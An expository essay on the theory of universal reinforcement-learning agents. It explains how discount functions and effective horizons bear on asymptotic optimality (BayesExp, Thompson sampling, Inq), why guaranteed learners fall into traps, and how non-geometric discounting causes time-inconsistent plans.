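Many discount functions have horizons that grow faster than under geometric discounting but more slowly than under power discounting. Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, and their negative result to any computable discount function whose horizon keeps reaching some fixed multiple of the agent's age. Lattimore settled both questions in his 2013 doctoral thesis, whose theorems Leike restates. An agent called BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon never shrinks and grows sublinearly, meaning that H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. If the growth is not sublinear, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

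Logarithmic horizons and the horizon of subgeometric discounting are both well within this limit. For ε = 0.05, a subgeometric agent at step one million looks about 6,000 steps ahead, or 0.6% of its age, while an agent with quadratic weights looks 19 million steps ahead. The guarantee still holds for the subgeometric agent, even though its horizon grows without bound. It fails when the horizon grows as fast as the agent's age, which is a narrower condition than the unbounded growth named in the claim.

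BayesExp acts like AIXI most of the time but explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by information gain. If w(ν) is the weight of environment ν before some new experience and w′(ν) the weight afterwards, the information gain is

Σ_ν w′(ν) · log(w′(ν)/w(ν))

which is zero if the weights don't change. As *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains, the agent compares the expected gain with a threshold ε_t that shrinks over time. When the gain is above the threshold, it follows the most informative policy it can find for one effective horizon. This is more efficient than tossing coins, which would hit on the right sequence of actions less and less often as the horizon grew.

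BayesExp formally requires H_t(ε_t)/ε_t to grow more slowly than t, so that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's steps. Cohen and colleagues note that if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information, I, to gain. If each burst is expected to gain at least ε_t, there can be only about I/ε_t bursts by step t. Each lasts up to H_t(ε_t) steps, so exploration takes at most about I · H_t(ε_t)/ε_t steps. With a sublinear horizon, the designer can always choose a threshold ε_t that falls slowly enough to meet the condition. With a horizon of 19t, a single burst that starts at step t ends at step 20t, by which point it has taken up 95% of the agent's steps.

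Lattimore and Hutter also considered a setting without discounting, in which an environment's rewards never add up to more than 1. Their negative theorems still hold there, but their positive one does not.

### Strong optimality and the role of chance

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function, so a bounded horizon does not make this guarantee possible for deterministic agents. In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. If the agent plays down for long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of that block is at most 3/8. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so it never does it after some step T. The second environment is the same, except that completing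 such a block after step T makes down give a reward of 1 from then on. Playing down forever is worth at least 3/4 there, but the agent never gets more than 1/2, so the gap is always at least 1/4.

With γ = 0.9, the block is only three steps long. An agent with this short horizon loses out forever because it never plays "down" three times in a row. The weak standard would allow it to keep testing this sequence at longer and longer intervals, but the strong standard does not allow a recurring loss of any fixed size.

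Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, nevertheless constructed an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. The agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), needs a bounded effective horizon. It does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because the theorem is about deterministic policies and Inq chooses some of its actions at random. The bounded horizon does not explain the different result, since the theorem already covers geometric discounting, which gives a bounded horizon too.

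Randomness makes a difference because a policy's value is an average over the agent's own future coin tosses. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 explores at each step t with probability 1/t, and exploring lowers its reward by 1/2. It explores infinitely often, but before the toss at step 1,000 its expected loss in value is less than 0.0005, and this loss keeps shrinking. A deterministic agent scheduled to explore at step 1,000 has an expected loss of at least 0.05 at that step and whenever it explores again. Even if the two agents took the same actions and received the same rewards, only the random agent's expected loss would go to zero.

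Inq explores through what Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An m-step expedition is the m-step plan that maximises expected information gain. At every step, Inq may take the next action of an expedition that starts now or that would have started a few steps ago. For each m-step expedition, the probability of doing so is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. The first bound keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes them go to zero as the agent runs out of things to learn.

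Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition. To complete one with m steps, it has to make the same random choice m times in a row. For a two-step expedition, the probability of that choice is at most 1/12 at each step, so the probability of completing the expedition is at most 1/144. Cohen and colleagues justify this apparent waste by explaining that if long expeditions locked the agent in, its value would drop sharply infinitely many times.

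The proof that Inq works uses the bounded horizon in one step, to get from accurate predictions to near-optimal action. For each fixed m, as the information runs out, Inq can learn almost nothing more from even the most informative m-step expedition, so its predictions become accurate for every course of action over the next m steps. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers nearly all the remaining weight at every age, so accurate predictions over m steps are enough for near-optimal action.

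An agent can learn to predict any fixed number of steps ahead without learning to predict over a growing horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that at step t the agent's error in predicting the next k steps is k/(k + t). For any fixed k the error goes to zero, but if the agent always looks t steps ahead, its error stays at 1/2. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open.

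### Random agents with growing horizons

Thompson sampling has a guarantee that requires no condition on how fast the horizon grows. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean, which is to say that

E[Δ_t] → 0 as t → ∞

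in every environment of a countable class, such as the class of all computable environments.

Leike explains intuitively why this works. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true environment can give, the agent acts on it, receives less than predicted, and learns that it was wrong. Environments that predict too little reward are harder to refute, because the agent may see exactly what they predict while it follows their best policies. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose best policies are good in the true environment, and the high rewards it then receives are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

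Optimality in mean allows a kind of failure that weak optimality does not. With the earlier weights 1/(k(k + 1)), in the environment where down gives a reward of 1/4, suppose an agent decides at each step 2^i, with probability 1/i, to play down until step 2^(i+1). The probability that it is exploring falls to 10% around step 1,000 and 5% around step one million. This probability tends to zero, so the expected gap does too. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent almost surely explores for infinitely many complete blocks, each of which pushes its average gap back up to at least 1/64. The agent is therefore optimal in mean in the first environment but not weakly optimal there.

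Like Inq, an agent can do better by not committing itself to a whole block. Suppose it starts playing down at every step 2^i but gives up at each following step with probability (ln i)/2^i. It lasts for the whole block with probability about 1/i, so it again completes infinitely many blocks. At any moment, though, the expected time before it stops is only about 1/ln i of the block's length, so its gap shrinks to zero, although very slowly. If there is a hidden reward, the agent eventually unlocks it and can then play down forever. This agent is strongly optimal in the first environment and in every version of the second, for any T, even though every deterministic agent fails the weak standard in at least one of them.

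That calculation shows that the proof against deterministic agents does not carry over to random ones. Leike stresses that the negative theorems on strong and weak optimality hold only for deterministic policies. The calculation doesn't settle the question Cohen and colleagues left open, because it covers only a tiny part of the computable environments.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, even with geometric discounting, because it follows the policy for each environment it draws for a whole effective horizon. In one example by Leike and colleagues, it repeatedly takes a second exploratory step when it should turn back after the first. Its value therefore falls short of the optimum by at least (γ − γ²)/2 infinitely often, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal in both of their papers, but Leike and colleagues had proved optimality in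 mean and left weak optimality open.

| Agents | Guarantee in computable environments | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All deterministic agents | Strong optimality is impossible | Any computable discount function |
| All deterministic agents | Weak optimality is impossible | Not sublinear |
| BayesExp | Weakly optimal | Sublinear and never shrinking |
| Thompson sampling | Optimal in mean | Any |
| Inq | Strongly optimal | Bounded |

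A short horizon can also hurt exploration in practice. Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with a single source of reward, letting each agent plan only six steps ahead. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. According to the paper, this was probably because when the agent sampled an environment whose reward it could not reach within six steps, it moved at random instead of heading for unexplored cells.

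### From discounted value to total reward

All these guarantees concern discounted value, but the people who run an agent may care more about its average reward over a long life. In his 2006 paper, Hutter compares the average reward up to step m, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, with the normalized discounted value of the rewards from step k on, as m and k grow. For any sequence of bounded rewards, if the discount weights never increase and both quantities converge, their limits are equal.

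Hutter measures the horizon here by Γ_k/γ_k, the remaining discount weight divided by the current weight. If this horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Power discounting satisfies both conditions, so one limit exists exactly when the other does.

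Suppose the rewards come in runs of increasing length: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward converges to 1/2, and so does the discounted value with weights 1/(k(k + 1)), because the horizon covers more and more runs. With geometric discounting, the horizon is fixed, so the runs eventually outgrow it and the discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, the average reward keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted value with weights 1/(k ln² k), whose horizon grows faster than the agent's age, still converges to 1/2.

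Horizons that grow in proportion to age therefore have an advantage here, although they rule out weak optimality for deterministic agents. Leike and colleagues find that a horizon between the two extremes works best for regret, which ignores discounting. They prove that an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and never increase, the horizon grows sublinearly, and the environment is recoverable. Sublinear regret means that the agent's average loss per step goes to zero. An environment is recoverable if the value lost through even the worst possible behaviour up to step t goes to zero as t grows, provided the agent then switches to the best policy.

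If the horizon grows linearly, the theorem can fail, because the agent may infinitely often spend a fixed fraction of its current horizon exploring. If the horizon is constant, recoverability is very demanding, because the environment must let the agent recover faster and faster over time. If the horizon grows without bound, recoverability holds in every environment with finitely many states where some policy can always take the agent from any state to any other, even if the agent cannot observe the state directly. Subgeometric discounting meets both requirements, because its horizon grows without bound but more slowly than linearly.

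## Why do agents that are guaranteed to learn end up in traps at any discount rate?

With a bounded effective horizon, Inq eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, but only given the situation it is in by then. In their paper on curiosity and the cat, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent with this kind of guarantee will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. For strongly optimal agents, the proof works with any discount function, so a shorter horizon does not protect them.

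### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns events and the contexts in which an agent could cause them. A context is a set of histories that a program can recognise, such as "the robot is at the edge of a cliff". An event is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the robot is destroyed at some point.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some context keeps recurring and a fixed, computable plan of k steps, started from that context, would cause the event with probability at least ε. Both k and ε > 0 must be the same each time the context recurs. For the robot, the plan might be to drive forward for three steps, which would have at least a 1% chance of destroying it.

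Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and its true environment satisfies what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that it is accessible only finitely many times. This includes good events, so the agent will eventually achieve anything it keeps having a recognisable chance to achieve, unless something else, such as its own destruction, removes the chance first.

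Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem covers every event, so it holds under any definition.

They call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital where the staff keep pens away because the patient could use one for self-destruction. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

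The formal condition is also broader than the word suggests. A robot meets it if someone builds a fence along the cliff, or if the danger fades so that the nth opportunity carries a risk of 1/n². In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) writes in summary that the agent will be incapacitated, "essentially it will die". That is a reasonable expectation for a robot among permanent hazards, but the theorem also allows the milder outcome.

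### The No Heaven Assumption

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent with a value close to 1 expects almost the maximum reward for nearly all of its effective horizon. The No Heaven Assumption rules out values that keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. In symbols,

lim sup V(π, μ, h) < 1 as t → ∞, with probability 1

The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often. If it gives a reward of 1 at every tenth step and 1/2 otherwise, the value for γ = 0.9 never rises above about 0.58.

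Whether the assumption holds can depend on the discount function. In the earlier example, rewards came in ever longer runs of 1s and 0s. With γ = 0.9, the value gets arbitrarily close to 1 at the start of the long runs of 1s, so the assumption fails. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the value converges to 1/2 and the assumption holds.

The assumption is there because an agent that already gets near-maximal rewards has little to gain from exploring. If its designers decided to give it such rewards forever and it recognised this, it could stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues liken to freezing its policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even where a heaven exists.

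### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the proof is the "try everything" lemma. If a context recurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent will carry out every computable plan from that context infinitely often, whatever the plan's length.

Suppose the agent earns 1/2 at every step and can always pull a lever. Each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing. Suppose also, for contradiction, that the agent survives three pulls and never pulls the lever again.

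A second environment could copy the true one until the fourth pull and then give a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable because a program can run the true environment and count pulls, so the agent's guarantee covers it.

The agent never makes a fourth pull, so it receives the same percepts in both environments. But in the second, pulling the lever would be worth 1 at every step, while the agent's policy is worth only 1/2. The difference never goes to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

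The same argument applies after any number of pulls, with a new imaginary environment each time. Evidence that the lever is deadly doesn't change this, because the imaginary environment is consistent with all the evidence so far. The argument needs the No Heaven Assumption only to guarantee the gap, which would vanish if the agent's value were already close to 1.

The argument also applies to agents that act at random. If the agent never pulls the lever again, its probability of ever doing so must tend to zero (except on a set of histories with probability 0), so the chance of reaching heaven adds less and less to its value. The agent can still let the probability of a pull at step t shrink like 1/t and pull the lever infinitely many times.

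Even that schedule can explore too little when opportunities are rare. If the lever appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent that pulls it with probability 1/t will pull it only twice on average over its whole life. A strongly optimal agent has to pull it infinitely often here too. Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that simple random exploration can miss features of an environment that appear only at exponentially rare steps.

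### Long plans and short horizons

With γ = 0.9, a heaven that begins 1,000 steps from now is worth about 10^(−46), so the agent has almost no reason to pursue it. A short horizon might therefore seem to protect an agent from dangers that take a long plan to reach.

The proof avoids this by adding one step at a time. The argument about the lever shows that the agent takes the first step of any plan infinitely often. Suppose it also completes the first 999 steps infinitely often, but completes the thousandth only finitely often. Then there is a computable environment in which completing the thousandth step one more time leads to heaven. Each time the agent has done 999 steps there, heaven is one action away and worth 1, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually take the thousandth step.

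Agents that are guaranteed to learn end up in traps even for γ = 0.01, where 99% of the remaining weight falls on the next reward. Exploring each next step eventually takes the agent through plans far longer than its horizon, even if it sees no value in those plans as a whole.

The lemma applies only to plans of fixed length, though. In the environments where deterministic agents with growing horizons failed, the sequence of actions needed to unlock the reward grew longer as the agent aged, so the lemma does not imply that an agent will complete such sequences.

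### How repeated trials lead to destruction

If destruction stays accessible, some plan causes it with probability at least ε each time, and the agent carries out that plan again and again. Trials can overlap when a plan takes several steps, so the proof counts only those that do not. The probability of surviving n of them is at most

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving is 37% after 100 trials, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. If ε is one in a million, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a million trials, but that chance still goes to zero as the number of trials grows.

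### The weaker guarantee

Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents. Every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where regular access requires the dangerous context to make up a lasting positive share of the agent's steps. A cliff that the robot reaches only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on doesn't count, because weak optimality allows mistakes this rare.

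The proof carries over to single-step plans but has a gap for longer ones. It shows that a weakly optimal agent can't regularly stand one step from a possible heaven and turn back, then concludes that this happens only finitely often. That doesn't follow, because it could happen infinitely often at a rate that tends to zero, which weak optimality allows.

A counterexample shows that this gap matters. Suppose γ = 0.9, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and eight downs in a row destroy the agent. The agent plays up at nearly every step and tests random sequences of actions in increasingly rare bursts. If a reward ever differs from these values, the agent switches to a standard weakly optimal policy. Until then, it never plays down eight times in a row.

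This agent is weakly optimal. Even if the eighth down led to heaven, starting the run of downs would be worth only 0.9^7, or about 0.478, which is less than the 1/2 from playing up. The agent would miss a better option only if it had already played several downs during a burst, and this becomes so rare that the average gap between its value and the optimal value still goes to zero. The agent also survives forever, even though it could follow a fatal plan from any step.

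With γ = 0.99, the same heaven would be worth 0.93 at the start of the run, so every weakly optimal agent would eventually have to complete the run. A weakly optimal agent that otherwise earns 1/2 must try plans up to 7 steps long with γ = 0.9, and up to 69 steps with γ = 0.99. The claim about horizons is therefore partly right for these agents. With a shorter horizon, they don't have to try some long fatal plans, but they are still not protected from a lever that kills with one pull.

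### Which infinity does the work?

A bounded horizon does not protect a strongly optimal agent from traps, and may even be what allows such an agent to exist. Cohen and colleagues' proof that Inq is strongly optimal covers only bounded horizons, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The destruction theorem applies to Inq at bounded horizons, but there may be no agents for it to apply to when the horizon grows this way.

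The number of dangerous opportunities matters. If the lever appears only ten times, an agent that pulls it every time still survives with probability 90%. Under the theorem, destruction would count as inaccessible here, because the context stops recurring.

The size of the hypothesis class also matters, because the proof needs a new imaginary environment after every failed trial. If the guarantee had to cover only environments in which heaven arrives by the hundredth pull or not at all, the agent could stop after 100 failures, with a 37% chance of surviving them.

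Most theorists restrict the class much further by assuming that environments are ergodic, which rules out traps. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one reason is that without this assumption an agent could become optimal just by jumping into a trap. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in a real environment, whereas one designed for the wrong kind of random noise often fails only slightly.

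The unbounded evaluation period turns a small risk into certain destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent can put off its next trial for any length of time, but it can never stop exploring for good. Leike points out that an agent's behavior over any finite number of steps doesn't affect whether it meets such a standard. Inq could repeat one safe action for its first billion steps, begin exploring only then, and still be strongly optimal.

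### What remains over a finite lifetime

The theorem therefore implies nothing about whether the agent survives any fixed number of steps. The risk depends on how often the agent explores. Suppose a lever is always within reach and the agent pulls it at step t with probability 1/t. Its chances of survival are then as follows.

| Risk per pull | Alive after 1,000 steps | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
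|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| 10% | 47% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.06% | 0.002% |

At a risk of 1% per pull, the agent's chance of survival doesn't fall to one half until around step 10^30. Its destruction is certain in the limit, but unlikely within any lifetime a designer would plan for. At a risk of 50%, the agent is almost certainly destroyed within 1,000 steps, and it lasts about two pulls on average.

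An agent that delayed exploration until after its lifetime would avoid the traps that exploring can lead to, but it would learn nothing from exploring in time to use it. A guarantee that the agent learns within a finite time forces it to explore within that time, and so to risk those traps. Suppose two environments are identical except that the first pull of a lever leads to heaven in one and to hell in the other. If the agent must find heaven within N steps with probability 95%, it must pull the lever within N steps with probability 95%. Because the environments look the same until the lever is pulled, the agent ends up in hell with the same probability in the other environment, whatever N and the discount function are.

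Lattimore and Hutter write that counting an agent in hell as optimal seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. They include PAC ("probably approximately correct") algorithms in this claim, which come with a limit on the number of steps at which they perform badly.

A small experiment shows the problem in a finite run with a short planning horizon. Cohen and colleagues had earlier compared Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in 10 × 10 grids. They added traps to the same kind of grid, with γ = 0.99 and planning again limited to six steps. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave an agent −30 at every step once it entered.

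The agents initially treated an unknown cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so their assumptions included the danger of unfamiliar cells. Over 20 runs, they still explored until they fell into traps, and they earned less on average than a guide that moved at random but had the trap locations. The danger can therefore appear long before the limit of infinite time. These results come from rough approximations in a deliberately harsh world, so they can't show how often a better planner would fall into a trap.

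### Is the guarantee worth having?

One response is to blame the standard of asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent that meets it has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. A Bayes-optimal agent can choose not to explore them.

Suppose an agent that earns 1/2 gives the lever a 1% chance of destroying it and a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to heaven. Pulling then changes its expected value by at most

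(0.000000001 − 0.01)/2 ≈ −0.005

before any cost in time. For γ close to 1 the loss is about 0.005, and a shorter horizon makes pulling no more attractive. The Bayes-optimal agent refuses at every horizon, while a strongly optimal agent must eventually pull however bad the odds are.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a story about one of them, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous. His caution was a failure by the standard of asymptotic optimality, which is a good reason to doubt the standard.

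They also argue that the result is more worrying than the known fact that agents designed for low regret fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret.

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything, but its caution still depends on its prior. In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, someone defending the paper pointed out that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. With a different prior, the agent might pull the lever at once. Bayes-optimality therefore protects the agent only if the designer can supply a prior that accounts for the real dangers.

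Another participant in the discussion questions whether an agent needs to prepare for every computable environment. People know that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without exploring exhaustively. The reply is that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more ordinary kinds of uncertainty an agent must still either give up knowledge, and the good policies it might reveal, or risk destruction.

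## Does time-inconsistency come from horizons that are too long?

An agent that knows its environment has no need to explore, but it can still fail by making plans and then dropping them. This happens when the relative weight it gives to two future dates changes as those dates approach. It can happen to an agent that looks only two steps ahead, and an agent whose horizon grows forever can still keep every plan it makes. Looking too far ahead is therefore not the cause, as it would have to be if unbounded horizons explained the failures of universal agents.

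### When an agent keeps its plans

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that may use different weights at every step. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to the reward at step t. At step k it follows the policy that maximises the expected value of

d(k, k)·r_k + d(k, k+1)·r_{k+1} + d(k, k+2)·r_{k+2} + …

and at step k + 1 it starts again with the weights d(k+1, t). Lattimore and Hutter arrange all these weights in a discount matrix, with one column for each step at which the agent makes a decision. For AIXI, every column is the same.

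They call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal by the weights of every column. Their main theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k > 0 such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the later weights must be a rescaling of the first ones. One direction is easy to prove, because multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

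Conversely, if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, some pair of rewards makes the agent change its mind. Take an agent that gives a reward j steps away the weight 1/(1 + j). At step 1, its weights for steps 10 and 11 are 1/10 and 1/11, so the later reward counts for 0.91 times as much as the earlier one. At step 10, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio is 0.5. Suppose the agent can have either 0.7 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. At step 1 it compares 0.070 with 0.091 and plans to wait. At step 10 it compares 0.7 with 0.5 and takes the smaller reward. Lattimore and Hutter's proof constructs such a pair for any two dates whose weight ratio changes, by setting the earlier reward halfway between the two ratios and the later one to 1.

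The theorem has no condition on the length of the horizon. It also covers all environments at once, so an agent with inconsistent weights may still stick to its plans in many of them.

### Weights counted from the present

Economists usually let the weight of a reward depend only on how far away it is. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that among such weights, only geometric ones guarantee consistent plans. He worked in continuous time, and Lattimore and Hutter derive the result for discrete time from their theorem.

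Let w_j be the weight of a reward j steps away. The reward at step t then has weight w_{t−1} at step 1 and w_{t−2} at step 2. If the agent is consistent, there is a constant α with

w_{t−2} = α · w_{t−1} for all t ≥ 2

Setting γ = 1/α gives w_1 = γ·w_0, w_2 = γ²·w_0 and so on, which is geometric discounting. No discounting (γ = 1) also passes the test, but the sum of the weights is then infinite.

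The best-known weights that fail are hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κj) for a reward j steps away, where a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount in roughly this way. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with κ = 1. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. Going home at any point is worth 0 and ends the episode. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

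−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the agent buys the membership. Once it has done so, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home and has lost the price of the membership. A geometric agent never does this. It buys and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise it doesn't buy.

The gym episode lasts at most three steps, so shortening the agent's life to three steps would not have helped. Non-geometric weights counted from the present can make an agent reverse its plan even within a very short life.

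The common kinds of weights compare as follows.

| Weights at step k for the reward at step t | Effective horizon | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime: 1 up to step m, then 0 | Shrinks with age | Yes |
| Geometric: γ^t | Constant | Yes |
| Power: t^(−β), with β > 1 | Grows with age | Yes |
| Moving horizon: 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | Constant | No |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + κ(t − k))^β, with β > 1 | Constant | No |
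| Equal weights up to step 2k, then 0 | Grows with age | No |

The hyperbolic weights here have an exponent β above 1 because the plain version, with β = 1, has an infinite sum. With κ = 1 and β = 2, 95% of the weight lies within the next 12 steps, whatever the agent's age. Both of the standard time-inconsistent cases, hyperbolic weights and a moving horizon, therefore have bounded horizons.

Of the two growing horizons in the table, only power discounting leaves the agent's earlier plans intact. With power discounting, the ratio between the weights of steps 1,000 and 2,000 never changes. The agent becomes more far-sighted only because the heavily weighted early steps pass, so later steps make up more of the remaining weight. The agent in the last row gives step 100 no weight until step 50, then gives it full weight. Lattimore and Hutter remark that children plan a few months or at most years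 ahead, while adults also think about retirement. An agent can acquire this kind of foresight with either horizon.

An agent with a moving horizon of one step cares only about its next reward. It has no preferences about later rewards, so it has no plan to break. It still counts as inconsistent under the theorem's definition, because all later actions are equally good by its first weights but not by its later ones.

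### Waiting for a better reward

Lattimore and Hutter use a simple environment to show how bad the consequences can be. At every step the agent can either wait or collect a single reward, after which it receives nothing more. If it has waited t steps, the reward is

(t + 1)/(t + 2)

so it gets 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on.

An agent with a moving horizon of two steps gives full weight to the current step and the next one. At the start it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The reward is always larger one step later, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing, even though it always plans to collect at the next step. The same happens with a moving horizon of ten steps or a million. With a horizon of one step, the agent collects 1/2 immediately.

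A geometric agent gives the reward after t steps a value of γ^t·(t + 1)/(t + 2). For γ = 0.9, the values for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so the agent waits two steps. For γ = 0.95 the best choice is t = 3, with a value of 0.686. In general, waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as

γ > 1 − 1/(t + 2)²

The right-hand side approaches 1, so for any fixed γ below 1 the agent eventually stops waiting. The condition is the same whether the agent checks it at the start or when it reaches that step, so the agent keeps to its plan.

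| Agent, starting at step 1 | Steps waited | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, 1 step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Moving horizon, 2 or more steps | Forever | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 3 | 4/5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 30 | 31/32 |
| Fixed lifetime, 1,000 steps | 999 | 1,000/1,001 |
| Weights 1/(t(t + 1)) | 0 | 1/2 |
| At step k, equal weights up to step 2k | Forever | 0 |

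The agent with weights 1/(t(t + 1)) collects at once because its horizon is very short in the early steps. If it first meets the offer at step 100, it waits 6 steps, and if it first meets it at step 10,000, it waits 69. Its horizon grows without bound, but it always collects the reward at the step it originally planned.

Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, which gives them a moving horizon. Hutter notes that this can work in practice, although it can make an agent change its plans. According to Lattimore and Hutter, serious time-inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay the way this environment does.

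### Two meanings of "finite horizon"

The difference between a fixed and a moving end date also settles a disagreement about AIXI. In an online exchange, one participant said that finite-horizon versions of AIXI have inconsistent preferences, even though they take the entire history into account and so can in effect track the time. The other had seen nothing irrational in caring about only a short period, but was thinking of a fixed end date, where an agent cares about the next five seconds, then after two seconds about the remaining three, and after seven seconds about nothing. The first seemed to mean a moving end date, where after two seconds the agent again cares about the next five. The second agreed that such preferences are inconsistent and make an agent less rational.

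Leike uses "finite horizon" in the first sense, for an agent that does not care what happens after some fixed step m. AIXI with a fixed m is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if the designer replaces m with k + h − 1 at every step k, so that the agent always plans h steps ahead. Knowing the time does not prevent this. The agent waiting for a better reward can count its steps, but at every step its weights favour waiting another step.

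### When the horizon really is infinite

An infinite lifetime can also cause procrastination, as with Hutter's lazy immortal agents. Without discounting, an immortal agent has no optimal policy in the waiting environment either. If it waits whenever waiting one more step would increase its reward, it will wait forever.

The result is the same as for an agent with a moving horizon, but the cause is different. The immortal agent gives every reward a weight of 1 at every step, so its preferences never change. At step 1 and at step 1,000, it prefers collecting after a million steps to collecting after a thousand. It fails because there is no best date to choose. Lattimore and Hutter allow weights with an infinite sum only in environments where the reward still available eventually shrinks to zero under every policy. The waiting environment violates this condition, because an agent that has already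 waited a million steps can still collect almost 1.

Taking the limit of ever longer lifetimes doesn't help, because the resulting policy again never collects. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an environment farsighted if the agent's best action at each step converges as the end date moves later, and warns that even then the limit can make no sense. The waiting environment is farsighted, because waiting is the best action for every end date after the current step.

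Hutter gives a similar warning about letting γ approach 1. The geometric agent waits for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, which is finite for every γ below 1 but goes to infinity in the limit. The designer therefore has to fix some γ in advance, and Hutter sees no obvious way to choose it. Nor can the agent safely raise γ as it gets older. Suppose that after t steps of waiting it uses

γ = 1 − 1/(2(t + 2)²)

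which gives 0.875 at first, then 0.944, then 0.969. Each value is an ordinary discount rate that would make the agent collect the reward eventually, if it kept that rate. But every value is also just high enough to make one more step of waiting worthwhile, so the agent never collects. In this case a growing horizon does lead to endless delay, because the agent recounts its weights from the present at every step. Power discounting lets the horizon grow without this problem.

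The procrastination paradox is a related puzzle from agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoning agents. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, it waits if it can prove that it will press the button later. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it may reach this conclusion at every step and never press the button. Optimal policies exist here, since pressing at any time is good enough, but the agent fails because its trust in its later selves is circular. A deadline prevents this, because at the last step the agent has no later self to rely on. Discounting the benefit also prevents it for an agent that maximises value, because pressing the button now is better than pressing it later.

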